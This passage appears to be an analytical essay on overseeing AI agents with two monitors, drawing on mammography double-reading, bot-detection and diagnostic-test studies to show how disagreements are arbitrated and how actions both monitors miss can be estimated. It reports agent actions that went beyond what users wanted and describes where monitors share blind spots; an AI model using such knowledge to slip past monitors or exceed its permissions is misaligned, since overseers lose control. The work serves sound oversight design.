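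*Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* (Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues, 2022) followed 487,118 women in Norway's national screening programme. Two radiologists independently scored each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (highly suspicious), and a score of 2 or more counted as a flag. They then discussed every case either had flagged, and consulted a third radiologist if they couldn't agree. Some of the counts below are differences between published counts.

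| Readers' verdicts | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share with a cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 16.4% |
| Only one flags | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 1.9% |
| Both pass | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The readers disagreed about 7.4% of the women, and this group had 23% of the cancers that screening found. A programme that recalled only women flagged by both readers would therefore have missed almost a quarter of these cancers. But women flagged by both readers were about eight times as likely to be found to have cancer as women flagged by only one, the same ranking as in the hypothetical example of 100,000 agent actions.

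Smaller UK audits found different shares of cancers among cases where the two readers disagreed. Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, found that 57 of 670 cancers in London (8.5%) came from conflicts. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, reports that 5,635 arbitrations at a service around Coventry found 128 cancers, a yield of 2.3%. Those 128 were only 3.6% of all the cancers. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, found 40 cancers among 815 conflicts at a unit in Northern Ireland, a yield of 4.9%. The results probably differ partly because of what counts as a flag. In Norway, a score of 2, meaning "probably benign", is enough, and this low threshold puts more cancers among the conflicts, along with many more healthy women.

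*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* found that second readers who could see the first reader's decision seemed to copy some of the recalls. Copying hides a disagreement, so the case never reaches an arbiter. A learned monitor could do the same if its prompt included the rule-based monitor's verdict, which is a good reason to leave that verdict out.

### Cancers that the arbiters dismissed

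The Norwegian radiologists dismissed 27,008 of the 35,818 conflicts, or about three in four. By the end of the next screening round, doctors had diagnosed cancer in 340 of the women whose cases were dismissed. They found 97 of these cancers between screenings ("interval cancers") and 243 at the next screening.

These figures don't give an exact error rate for the arbiters, because some of the tumours may have grown after the discussion or in a different place from the one a reader had flagged. If all 340 cancers were visible at the time of the discussion, the arbiters dismissed 33% of the cancers among the conflicts. Counting only the interval cancers lowers the figure to 12%.

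Women whose cases the radiologists had discussed and dismissed had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer of women whom both readers had passed, after adjusting for age and whether it was their first screening. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest screening women again after one year instead of two if the readers disagreed and the case was dismissed. An operator could similarly follow up on actions approved after the monitors disagreed, for example by asking the supplier a week later whether the money arrived.

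### Cancers that both readers passed

Of the 911 interval cancers in Norway, 735 occurred in women whom both readers had passed. That is slightly more than the 697 cancers found through conflicts, but many of the 735 were probably not visible on the mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%). *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* gives a share of 13% for a UK cohort and a national figure of about 20%.

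If shares of 13% to 31% also applied in Norway, both readers overlooked between about 95 and 230 visible cancers. Conflicts between the readers would then have exposed at least three times as many. For the women concerned, though, the total is still 735, whether or not the cancers were visible. The payment to the thief who had altered the vendor database is like an invisible cancer, because it looks correct to any monitor that reads only that database.

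Counts of cancers also leave out how serious they were. The cancers found through conflicts had a median diameter of 11 mm, and 16% had spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancers after two passes had a median diameter of 19 mm, and 40% had spread to the lymph nodes, partly because they had longer to grow. Still, a review process can look better than it is if the errors it catches are milder than the ones it misses.

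### An AI system as the second reader

A radiologist and a learned system are closer to a pair of unlike monitors than two radiologists are, because radiologists have similar training. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested such a pairing in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using past mammograms from two London centres, covering 45,602 women whose later diagnoses were known. They kept the first reader's original verdict and replaced the second reader's with that of a Google AI system. Pairs drawn from 22 readers then arbitrated the cases, both with the AI as second reader and with the two original human verdicts.

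At the centre that arbitrates only conflicts, the share of women who needed arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4%. The extra conflicts included real cancers, but the arbiters dismissed most of them. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages and cover 723 women with cancer. The original readers had not found the cancer in 371 of these women, who were diagnosed between screenings or at the next one.

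| | Two human readers | One human reader and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers flagged by at least one reader | 403 | 473 |
| Cancers recalled after arbitration | 347 | 356 |

Using the AI increased the number of cancers flagged by 70 but the number recalled by only nine. The arbiters overruled 93 correct AI flags, 80 of them for cancers that the original readers had not found.

Some of these decisions were reasonable given the evidence. Warren and colleagues knew the tumour's location in 84 of the 93 cases. In 36 of those, the AI had correctly flagged the case but marked the wrong place. In another 20, it had marked the tumour along with other areas. The arbiters could also see from earlier mammograms, which the AI did not use, that a suspicious area had not changed in years. They overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms.

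When the monitors disagree about a risky action, review can stop it only if the reviewer recognises the risk. A learned monitor that gives only a score leaves the reviewer in much the same position as an arbiter given a mark in the wrong place. The monitor should point to the step or field that caused the flag.

Arbiters also differ from one another. When they reviewed the two original human verdicts, the study's arbiters dismissed 26 of the 352 cancers (7%) that the screening service had found from the same images.

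### A check on the finished human decision

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used an AI system in a working Scottish service. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with arbitration where needed, and found 106 cancers among 10,889 women. The AI flagged another 1,345 women whom the service had not recalled. Readers looked at these cases again, recalled 55 women and found 11 more cancers.

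Thus 0.8% of the reviews found a cancer, but 63% took the readers 30 seconds or less. Arbiters had already dismissed four of the 11 cancers once. The other seven had not gone to arbitration, so both readers had presumably missed them. Adding a different kind of checker turned those joint misses into disagreements. Follow-up is incomplete, so nobody knows how many of the 1,290 women whose flags the readers dismissed have cancer.

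A larger Norwegian study suggests that the same approach could reach many more joint misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 38% of the interval cancers. But flagging a tenth of all women would create a lot of work, and the London arbiters' decisions suggest that reviewers would dismiss many of those cancers again. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, concludes that whether AI raises or lowers recalls seems to depend on the threshold and how arbiters handle conflicts, not the algorithm.

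### Two bot detectors on the same web traffic

Security tools, unlike mammogram readers, face attackers who adapt to them. *Detecting Malicious Web Scraping Activity* (Marques, Dabbabi and colleagues, 2018) compared two tools that monitored a travel company's web shop for scraping, the bulk copying of prices and other content by programs. The commercial tool mainly runs small tests in each visitor's browser, but also uses learned models of behaviour, custom rules and a list of known offenders. The company's own tool, Arcane, analyses the server's logs afterwards and uses hand-written functions to score each visit on features such as its length and number of requests. The pair is therefore not a clean example of a rule-based monitor and a learned one, but the two tools do use different evidence.

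The company labelled about five million requests from five days in May 2018:

| Verdicts | Scraping requests | Other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 1,369,281 | 353 |
| Only the commercial tool flags | 146,998 | 270 |
| Only Arcane flags | 1,430,200 | 43,356 |
| Both pass | 1,878,532 | 159,439 |

The tools disagreed on a third of the scraping requests, and another 39% got past both tools. If the tools' misses had been independent, 29% would have got past both.

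About 97% of the requests the two tools disagreed on were scraping, barely more than the 96% of all requests that were. If scraping made up 1% of requests and the error rates stayed the same, about 1.5% of the disagreements would be scraping. It would then matter a lot which tool flagged the request, because about 19% of those flagged only by the commercial tool would be scraping, compared with 1.4% of those flagged only by Arcane.

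Marques and colleagues then looked for a pattern in Arcane's false alarms. Each request carries a "user agent", a line of text that identifies the visitor's browser. When fewer than 1,000 internet addresses had used a user agent, the commercial tool also caught every scraping request that Arcane caught. Ignoring Arcane's flags in those cases cut the share of legitimate requests that at least one tool flagged from 21.6% to 0.4%, while the share of scraping caught stayed at 61%. If scraping made up 1% of requests, the share of disagreements that turned out to be scraping would rise from 1.5% to about half.

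That is a large gain from one simple filter, and an operator with a record of past disagreements could look for similar patterns. But Marques and colleagues used the same five days of traffic to find the filter and to measure its effect. A scraper who learned of the filter could also evade it by switching to rarer user agents.

The rate at which the tools disagree may not be stable. An earlier paper, *Using Diverse Detectors for Detecting Malicious Web Scraping Activity* (Marques, Dabbabi and colleagues, 2018), covers a sample from March of the same year. The tools disagreed on 3.6% of those requests, and in most of these cases only the commercial tool flagged the request. In May they disagreed on 32%, and in most cases only Arcane flagged the request. The two samples may come from different web shops, and the March requests had no labels, so it is unclear which tool was right. An operator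 who had planned staffing around the March rate would still have needed about nine times as many reviewers in May.

No team could read the 1.6 million splits from May one by one, but many requests come from the same program, so a reviewer could judge those requests together. This might also work for an agent that retries a blocked action in twenty slightly different forms.

### When AI companies involve a person

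Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has both written rules and a learned monitor, but it doesn't send disagreements between them to a person. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, rules first allow low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project. All other actions go to a language-model classifier. The classifier never examines actions the rules have allowed, so those actions can't produce a disagreement. Control returns to the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

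The classifier has two stages that can disagree. A fast stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions and makes the final decision. Adding the slower stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

Anthropic could instead have had a person review the actions that the second stage released. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, that person would find about one dangerous action in every 800 reviewed. Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt, so this is a poor test of dissimilar monitors, but it shows why a company might resolve such disagreements automatically.

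In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The user is the best person to ask about that, but an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that users often approve such requests without reading them closely. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

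| Dangerous commands, of 1,053 | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejects | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier caught 89%. The testers rejected 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands the classifier missed. Their rejection rate for dangerous commands also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

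This is discouraging for anyone planning a long review queue, but the experiment did not test how people review splits. The testers saw an ordinary request, with no warning that a monitor had objected, and they were not working on their own projects. The form of the question may also matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve, compared with 3% of single permission requests, although more of the plans may deserve rejection. Anthropic was also testing its own product.

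OpenAI also relies on the customer as the reviewer. Its guide for developers, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent works. The system can stop the conversation, but the action may already have happened by then. OpenAI asks developers to show the available error information to the user or operator, who should compare the agent's actions with the intended work. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that users can sometimes read the findings and let a paused chat continue.

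Customers know what they asked for, which an outside reviewer would have to work out. But they may have no training in security, and they usually want the task finished. Some also have little information, because OpenAI can't provide a detailed explanation when a request uses its no-data-retention option.

OpenAI's guide says that a flag does not prove a mistake, and that the system can miss problems and stop legitimate work. It does not give the number of flags, the share that are false alarms, or how often customers let the agent continue. It also does not mention comparing the monitor's output with a second monitor's.

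### From mammograms to agent actions

Screening readers get far more practice at a single task than most people who review agents. The median radiologist in the Norwegian study read 2,992 examinations a year, all to answer the same question. A person who reviews disagreements between an agent's monitors may see a payment, a change to a program and a message to a customer within ten minutes. The arbiters' error rates are therefore probably lower than an operator should expect from its own reviewers, at least until those reviewers specialise.

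Arbiters can also order more tests instead of deciding from the image alone whether a woman has cancer, an option many agent reviewers lack. In Norway, they recalled 8,810 women after a conflict and found cancer in 8% of them. Similarly, an agent reviewer could phone the supplier before approving a payment, or make a backup before allowing a deletion.

Screening allows time for the calls and backups because a woman can wait some days for a result, but an agent may propose its next action within seconds. If the agent has to stop at every disagreement, the operator will be under pressure to raise the monitors' thresholds or to let unanswered requests through.

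The medical figures are even less reliable when adversaries are involved. A fraudster who knows that a person reviews payments on which the monitors disagree has a reason to look for payments that both monitors pass. Reviewers would then find fewer real frauds among the disagreements, and an operator who tracked only those finds might conclude that fraud had declined.

In medicine, missed cases are usually discovered later. A growing tumour causes symptoms or appears at the next screening, and the registry links the diagnosis to what each reader had decided. Some of an AI agent's mistakes are also discovered, as when a supplier complains about a missing payment, but a leaked password may never be traced to the action that leaked it. An operator therefore has to check some of the actions that neither monitor flagged to estimate how many risky ones both missed.

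## Estimating what both monitors missed

Reviewing every disagreement can't show how often both monitors wrongly passed an action, because the reviewer never sees those actions. Medical laboratories had the same problem when they re-tested only the patients on whom two tests disagreed.

### Re-testing only the conflicts

A laboratory that evaluates a new test for an infection often has only an older, imperfect test to compare it with. In discrepant analysis, the laboratory runs both tests on every patient and uses a third, better test only where the first two disagree. It corrects those results and assumes that all the agreements were right. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, advises against this. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example with 220 patients:

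| Test results | Patients | Have the condition | Counted as having it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Only the new test positive | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only the old test positive | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both negative | 171 | 6 | 0 |

The new test detected 44 of the 51 real cases (86%). After discrepant analysis it seems to have detected 45 of 46 (98%), because the six cases that both tests missed are not counted. The third test in the example is perfect, so the error comes entirely from the choice of patients to re-test.

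Re-testing can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so even a coin flip in place of the third test would improve the apparent agreement, as the FDA points out. Hadgu (1999), in *Discrepant analysis*, calls the method unscientific as well as biased, because the new test helps to determine who is counted as having the disease. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, note that the uncorrected figures are biased too, and that either the corrected or the uncorrected figures may be closer to the truth.

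Researchers still use the practice despite the criticism. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that agreement on positive results improved to 95.3% after researchers investigated 62 conflicting results, although 34 of the conflicts remained unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* also describes an investigation of conflicts, but its researchers left the performance figures unchanged.

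An operator can make the same mistake with two monitors by reviewing every disagreement but assuming that every agreement is correct. In the running example of 100,000 actions, both monitors flag 154 actions, of which 54 are risky. The learned monitor then seems to miss 3% of risky actions when it actually misses 10%, and the rules seem to miss 18% when they actually miss 40%. If the operator also reviews the double flags, the estimates rise to about 6% and 38%, which are still too low. If the rules miss every risky action that the learned monitor misses, the learned monitor seems to miss none.

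Reviewing the actions on which the monitors disagreed shows which monitor catches more. The learned monitor caught 36 risky actions that the rule-based monitor passed, and the rule-based monitor caught six that the learned monitor passed. Calculating each monitor's miss rate requires the total number of risky actions, including those that both monitors missed.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists have a method for estimating a total that they can't count. They catch some animals, mark them and release them, then catch a second group and see how many carry a mark. If a tenth of the second group is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of the population. For two monitors, the estimate is

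total risky actions ≈ (caught by the rules × caught by the learned monitor) / caught by both

With independent misses this gives 60 × 90 / 54 = 100, which is correct. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, derive an equivalent formula for the part that nobody saw:

joint misses ≈ (caught only by the rules × caught only by the learned monitor) / caught by both

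This gives 6 × 36 / 54 = 4, again correct. But both formulas assume that the misses are independent. Applying the second one to the other overlaps considered earlier shows what happens when they are not:

| How the misses overlap, per 100 risky actions | True joint misses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No joint misses at all | 0 | 8 |
| Each monitor is strong where the other is weak | 1.2 | 6.7 |
| Conditional independence | 4 | 4 |
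| Both are weak on meaning | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| The rules miss everything the learned monitor misses | 10 | 0 |

The estimate falls as the true number rises. In the last row, the first formula gives 60 × 90 / 60 = 90. This equals the number of risky actions caught, so the operator would conclude there were no joint misses when there were 10. Chapman's correction, which is standard for small counts, also gives 90.

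The method is also used in software inspection, where several people separately read a document and list its defects. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its introduction there to 1992. Early users didn't know the true number of defects, so they could only ask the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) checked the estimates against requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were usually too low, as they would be if some defects were easy for everyone to find and others hard. The best versions of the method had a median error of 5% to 16% with four or five inspectors. No version was accurate enough with fewer than four, and an operator with two monitors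 has the equivalent of two inspectors.

The estimate can also be too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes two programs that extracted citations from the same texts, one by label and one by name. The second found only 21.4% of what the first found, because an author who cites by label doesn't need to cite by name. Rules that check only fields and a model that judges only meaning could overlap as little, and the formula's estimate would then include joint misses that don't exist.

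False alarms inflate the estimate far more, so a risky action counts as "caught" only if a person has confirmed the danger. An operator who put raw flags into the first formula would get 2,058 × 5,085 / 154, or about 68,000 risky actions instead of 100. To get the right inputs, people would have to review nearly 7,000 flagged actions.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) mentions a way to replace the independence assumption with a limit on how strongly two lists depend on each other, which gives a range instead of a single number. For example, the operator might assume that the odds of the rules missing a risky action are between one and five times as high when the learned monitor misses it as when it doesn't. The estimate of 4 then becomes a range of 4 to 20. The range better reflects the uncertainty, but the operator still has to choose the limit, and if either direction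 of split contains no risky actions, the range is zero to zero for any finite limit.

### Estimating error rates without any answers

Hui and Walter (1980) proposed a way to estimate the error rates of two tests when nobody knows any patient's true condition. It requires two groups of patients with different rates of the disease. An operator might use payments to new suppliers and payments to established ones as the two groups.

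The method uses two groups of actions so that there are as many independent counts as unknowns. Each group's actions fall into four cells (both monitors flag, only the first flags, only the second flags, both pass). Once a group's total is known, three of these counts determine the fourth, so two groups provide six independent counts. The six unknowns are a miss rate and a false-alarm rate for each monitor and a base rate for each group. A single group would provide only three independent counts for five unknowns.

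The solution is correct only under several assumptions:

- The monitors are conditionally independent, among risky actions and among harmless ones.
- Each monitor has the same error rates in both groups.
- The groups have different base rates.
- Each monitor flags risky actions more often than harmless ones. Otherwise the same counts would fit with the two labels swapped.

The last condition is easy to meet. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses a related statistical model for repeated verdicts by one language model. The smallest language model tested accepted 79% of wrong answers but still qualified, because it accepted right answers more often (88%). However, the size of this gap affects how well the method can recover the truth, according to the paper.

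The assumption that error rates are equal in the two groups is harder to defend. A new supplier may have no account number on file, so a rule that compares account numbers would work differently in each group. Hawkins and colleagues also call the independence assumption highly questionable in most cases.

If the rules miss everything that the learned monitor misses, solving the equations for the running example gives estimated miss rates of almost 0% for the learned monitor and 33% for the rules. The estimated number of risky actions is 89, while the true number is 100. This is almost the same error as with capture-recapture, and it can't be detected from the fit because fitting six unknowns to six numbers leaves no data to check the result against.

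The method is also sensitive to small errors when risky actions are rare. Suppose the misses are independent, but the monitors share false alarms on 0.2% of harmless actions instead of the expected 0.1%. The estimated miss rates stay correct, but the method counts most of the extra double flags as evidence of danger, so it estimates about 300 risky actions per 100,000 instead of 100. Later versions allow for dependence, but they add unknowns, so the operator needs more data or more assumptions.

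### Auditing double passes at random

A more direct approach is to have a person check a random sample of the actions that both monitors passed. If a share r of these is risky, the chance that n audits find none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. So after n audits with no risky action, the operator can be 95% confident that

share of double passes that are risky < 3/n (approximately)

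| Audits, none risky | Upper limit on the share | Upper limit among 93,011 double passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 930 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 93 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9 |
| 70,000 | 0.0043% | 4 |

In the running example, four of the 93,011 double passes are risky. At that rate, an auditor would need to review about 70,000 double passes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one risky action, which would take more than 2,300 hours at two minutes each. For this one batch, 49,000 would be enough, because the pool shrinks as the auditor works through it. A few hundred audits can detect a monitor that has stopped working, or a new kind of harmful action that has become common, but not a rate this low.

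The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every risky action they review. If the auditor notices only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/n. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate the limit would rise to about 22/n.

Sampling some groups more heavily than others makes better use of review time. Jarmak illustrates this with 1,000 items that include 20 defects. A sample of 100 in natural proportions contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Sampling defects more heavily gives a steadier figure, but the results need reweighting to describe the original mix. The operator doesn't know which double passes are defects, but can sample more heavily from large payments or from actions that scored just below the learned monitor's threshold.

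A third monitor that reads a different source can also narrow the search. Suppose it flags half of the risky actions that both monitors missed and 1% of the harmless actions that both passed. A reviewer would then find two risky actions among about 930 flagged. That yield of 0.2% is not far below the 0.3% for actions that only the rule-based monitor flags. The Scottish screening service did something similar when it ran an AI system over mammograms that two people had already read.

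Nearly all of the third monitor's flags are false, so its flag rate can't serve as an estimate of the joint-miss rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) compares several ways to estimate a failure rate from a small set of human labels and a larger set of model verdicts. An operator could use such a method here if the human labels include some actions the third monitor passed.

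### Planting actions with known answers

Planted tests avoid the long search for a rare event. The operator writes some risky actions, runs both monitors on them without letting the actions take effect, and counts how many pass both. If 4 of 100 pass both, the 95% range for the joint-miss rate is about 1% to 10%. Reviewers don't have to judge whether the actions are risky, because the operator wrote them to be.

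In 1972, Mills proposed planting defects in programs, as Briand and colleagues recount. The share of planted defects that testers find is used to estimate the share of real ones they find. In the running example, the monitors between them catch 96 real risky actions. If they also catch 96 of 100 planted ones, the estimated total of real risky actions is 96 / 0.96 = 100, so both monitors missed an estimated four.

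This works only if planted and real dangers are equally hard to catch. Briand and colleagues cite Musa's objection that planted defects are much easier to find than real ones. If only one planted action in 100 got past both monitors, the operator would estimate that both had missed one real danger when they had missed four.

Planted actions also cover only the dangers that someone thought of. A team that overlooked false police tips when writing the rules would probably overlook them again when writing the tests. Someone who did not write the rules should therefore write the tests, and past incidents are a good source of test cases. Random audits find fewer risky actions per hour, but they can find a kind nobody expected. Planting a few known dangerous actions in the review queue would show how often reviewers miss them.

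### Why testing can't confirm independence

A long test with no joint misses doesn't justify multiplying the two monitors' miss rates when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli explain why in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). Suppose two separately written versions of a program each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

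The rate of joint failure enters the formula for system failure without being multiplied by another small number, so engineers have to measure it. This takes about as much testing as measuring the reliability of the whole system. Butler and Finelli write of such experiments that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". A test can reveal dependence large enough to detect, but can't establish that very reliable programs fail independently.

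The monitors in the running example are weak enough to avoid this problem. If their misses were independent, 4% of risky actions would get past both, compared with 10% if their misses overlapped completely. A few hundred planted actions would usually be enough to distinguish these two cases, at least for the kinds of danger planted.

The joint-miss rate is harder to estimate when the monitors are better. If each monitor misses 1% of risky actions and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01%. A thousand planted actions without a joint miss would put the rate below about 0.3%. That rules out complete overlap, but still allows up to 30 times as many joint misses as independence would produce. To lower the limit to 0.01%, the operator would have to come up with about 30,000 realistic planted actions and see no joint misses.

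### Dividing 2,000 reviews

The FDA describes checking all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, which is a better design than discrepant analysis. Hawkins and colleagues show how to combine samples from all four combinations of the two tests' results. In their hypothetical example with 3,000 patients, applying a perfect test to 200 patients from each combination estimates a new test's detection rate to within 1.4 percentage points. This takes 800 checks, while a plain random sample would need about 1,450 for the same precision.

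About two-thirds of those patients had the condition, so every cell was informative. Dividing the sample equally among the cells would work badly for an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless. A sample of 200 actions that both monitors passed would almost certainly contain no risky ones, and the upper limit on the share of risky actions among all double passes would still be 1.5%, or nearly 1,400 actions.

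Suppose the operator in the running example can afford 2,000 reviews, about 67 hours of work. The table compares a division that finds as many risky actions as possible with one that also tests the monitors:

| Verdicts | Actions | Reviews per risky action found | Find the most | Also test the monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 154 | 3 | 154 | 154 |
| Only the learned monitor flags | 4,931 | 137 | 1,846 | 796 |
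| Only the rules flag | 1,904 | 317 | 0 | 750 |
| Both pass | 93,011 | About 23,000 | 0 | 300 |

Both divisions include every double flag. The system has already blocked those actions, so reviewing them prevents no harm, but it takes about five hours and releases 100 harmless ones. If the reviewer picks splits at random, they find about 13 risky ones under the first division and about eight under the second. The second division provides extra information but misses about five more risky splits, which would be too many if a single bad payment could ruin the company.

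The 750 reviews of actions that only the rules flagged test whether the rules add to what the learned monitor catches. If the two monitors' misses are independent, six of these 1,904 actions are risky, and 750 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would suggest that the rules catch little that the learned monitor misses. The operator would then have reason to distrust any capture-recapture estimate and to spend money on a different second monitor. Repeating this test every few months may be enough. Between tests, the 750 reviews can go to actions that only the learned monitor flagged.

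Reviewing the highest-scoring of those splits first will probably find more risky actions than reviewing them at random. But a random sample lets the operator estimate the total number of risky actions, because each one found in a random 796 of 4,931 represents about six. A reasonable compromise is to choose most of the 796 by score and the rest at random.

The 300 double passes should also be chosen at random, perhaps with extra weight on large payments and changes to bank details. Reviewing them will nearly always turn up nothing, but the results can be combined across rounds if the agent and its monitors stay the same. Ten clean rounds would bring the upper limit down to 0.1%. If a simple random sample of 300 contains one risky action, the estimate for the whole batch is about 310, three times the total number of risky actions in the example. The operator should then move most of the next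 round's reviews to double passes.
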